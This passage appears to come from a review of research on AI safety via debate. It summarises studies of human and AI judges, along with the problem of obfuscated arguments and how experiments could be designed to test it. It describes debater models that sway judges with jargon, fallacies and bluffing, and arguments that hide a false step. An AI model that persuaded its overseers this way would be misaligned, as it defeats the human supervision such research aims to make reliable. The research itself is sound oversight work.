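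The judge did no measurably better after a full debate than after reading the answer and one criticism. This is good news for anyone who wants supervision to take little effort, but it means that the experiment hardly tested the step-by-step descent through an argument tree that debate is supposed to make possible. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer. A commenter on the update said that this sounded like "a scaffolded grader" and that he wanted tests in which the debaters were opponents.

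#### When people judge

People who lack expertise can be tempted to trust the model instead of judging its answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, participants were most accurate when they exchanged no messages with the model. Recchia and colleagues think people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy is more accurate than the person or the model alone, but it leaves the model's answers unchecked where the person knows nothing.

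Recchia and colleagues' own experiments used models from 2023 and questions on law, surgery and the translation of Lojban, an invented language that few people can read. In a preliminary study, the model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who could talk to it were right 69 per cent of the time, or 73 per cent if they also saw a short argument for each answer. In the main study, participants could research the model's answers online for up to several weeks. They became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers didn't test longer debates, so their results are evidence about how readily people defer to a model, not about what a strong opponent could do.

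Debate has done better than consultancy, in which a single adviser tries to persuade the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Among people who held mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64 to 71 per cent, while consultancy lowered it from 63 to 56 per cent.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known topics in science and technology, and balanced the study so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued before each judge, with three turns of at most 100 words each and no hidden text. The judges' accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy made no difference.

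Debate corrected many of the judges' false beliefs, but their final accuracy was low. The percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 judges at first and 53 at the end. With that many judges, a score of 57.6 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47 to 68 per cent, so the experiment can't show that they ended up better than a coin flip. Combining the verdicts of several judges, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65 per cent.

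AI judges didn't benefit in the same way. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop could be due to chance, and from 72 to 48 per cent for the small open model Gemma-3-4B. Most of these models probably had the relevant facts already, so a debate could give them little new information and could still mislead them. Carro and colleagues also point out that the questions were hard because they involved unfamiliar facts, not because they required long chains of reasoning.

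A debater can also persuade people without adding evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about detective stories that the 369 judges hadn't read. They rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim that would stick in the judge's mind. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent person.

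But the opponent's speeches stayed the same, so nobody in the debate objected to the jargon or the fallacies, as a real opponent would have every reason to do. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. Their experiment shows that such tricks can sway people, but not that they would still work if the opponent could answer them.

### Experiments that could expose an obfuscated argument

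These results give little evidence about how often a debater could use an argument whose false step nobody can find. Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the 2020 physics debates had been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect the problem. He and his colleagues at UK AISI hoped to encourage more experiments with people and to build sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments.

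One difficulty is sample size. If obfuscated arguments reduced the accuracy of debate verdicts from 90 to 85 per cent, a study would need nearly 700 judgements in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also need to establish why the judges were wrong, since capital letters in the arguments could equally cause a five-point fall.

More judges wouldn't help if the debates can't contain such an argument. If each of three turns doubled the number of leaf claims, there would be only eight, and a patient judge could check them all. Questions about stories are also unsuitable, because an opponent can search the whole text for the false claim.

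Debaters must be skilled enough to build obfuscated arguments and have a reason to use them. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the critics won by bluffing, and a critic that can win by using capital letters has no reason to construct a subtle argument with a hidden flaw. Barnes and her colleagues met obfuscated arguments only after they had changed the rules to stop cruder tricks, so the problem may not show up until judges are hard to fool in other ways.

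Barnes therefore favours better-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wants experiments to test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether they do significantly better than with some other method. Showing a small improvement takes many judgements, which pushes researchers towards cheap, shallow debates. Irving agreed and said the high standard had set her experiments apart from some later ones.

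None of the studies with human judges described here reached her team's target of more than 90 per cent accuracy, although Khan and colleagues came close when the texts were hidden from the judges. The target matters because a developer would train a model on the judges' verdicts. If a judge is wrong about a tenth of the questions and the errors follow a pattern, the model can learn that pattern.

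Experiments with informed judges cost more per debate, and researchers have to keep some gap in expertise between judge and debater, because an expert in the exact subject could answer the question without a debate. For a dispute about organic chemistry, a physicist might be a better judge, since she can follow a technical argument but lacks a chemist's experience. People could also play the debaters, as Irving and Askell proposed in 2019, so that researchers could study hard questions without waiting for models that debate well. In a paper from UK AISI, Voudouris and colleagues list verification beyond a supervisor's expertise as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision that need this kind of research.

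An experiment could also allow the judge to leave a debate undecided. Anthropic (2023) included this option in its plans for debate training so that judges would not have to give a verdict when neither side had made a clear case. Researchers could then measure how many true conclusions cautious judges decline to accept along with the false ones, which accuracy alone does not show.

Pfau tries to test judgement that is hard to reduce to rules by asking whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem. The debaters see the proof and the judge doesn't, which was a weakness of the story experiments, but here the hidden text mainly gives the researchers a known answer. As long as the debaters can't simply quote the page, the honest one has to turn a sense of what makes a proof natural into claims the judge can assess. Debaters advising on which experiment to run next would have to explain their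 judgement in the same way, but no textbook contains the answer to that question.
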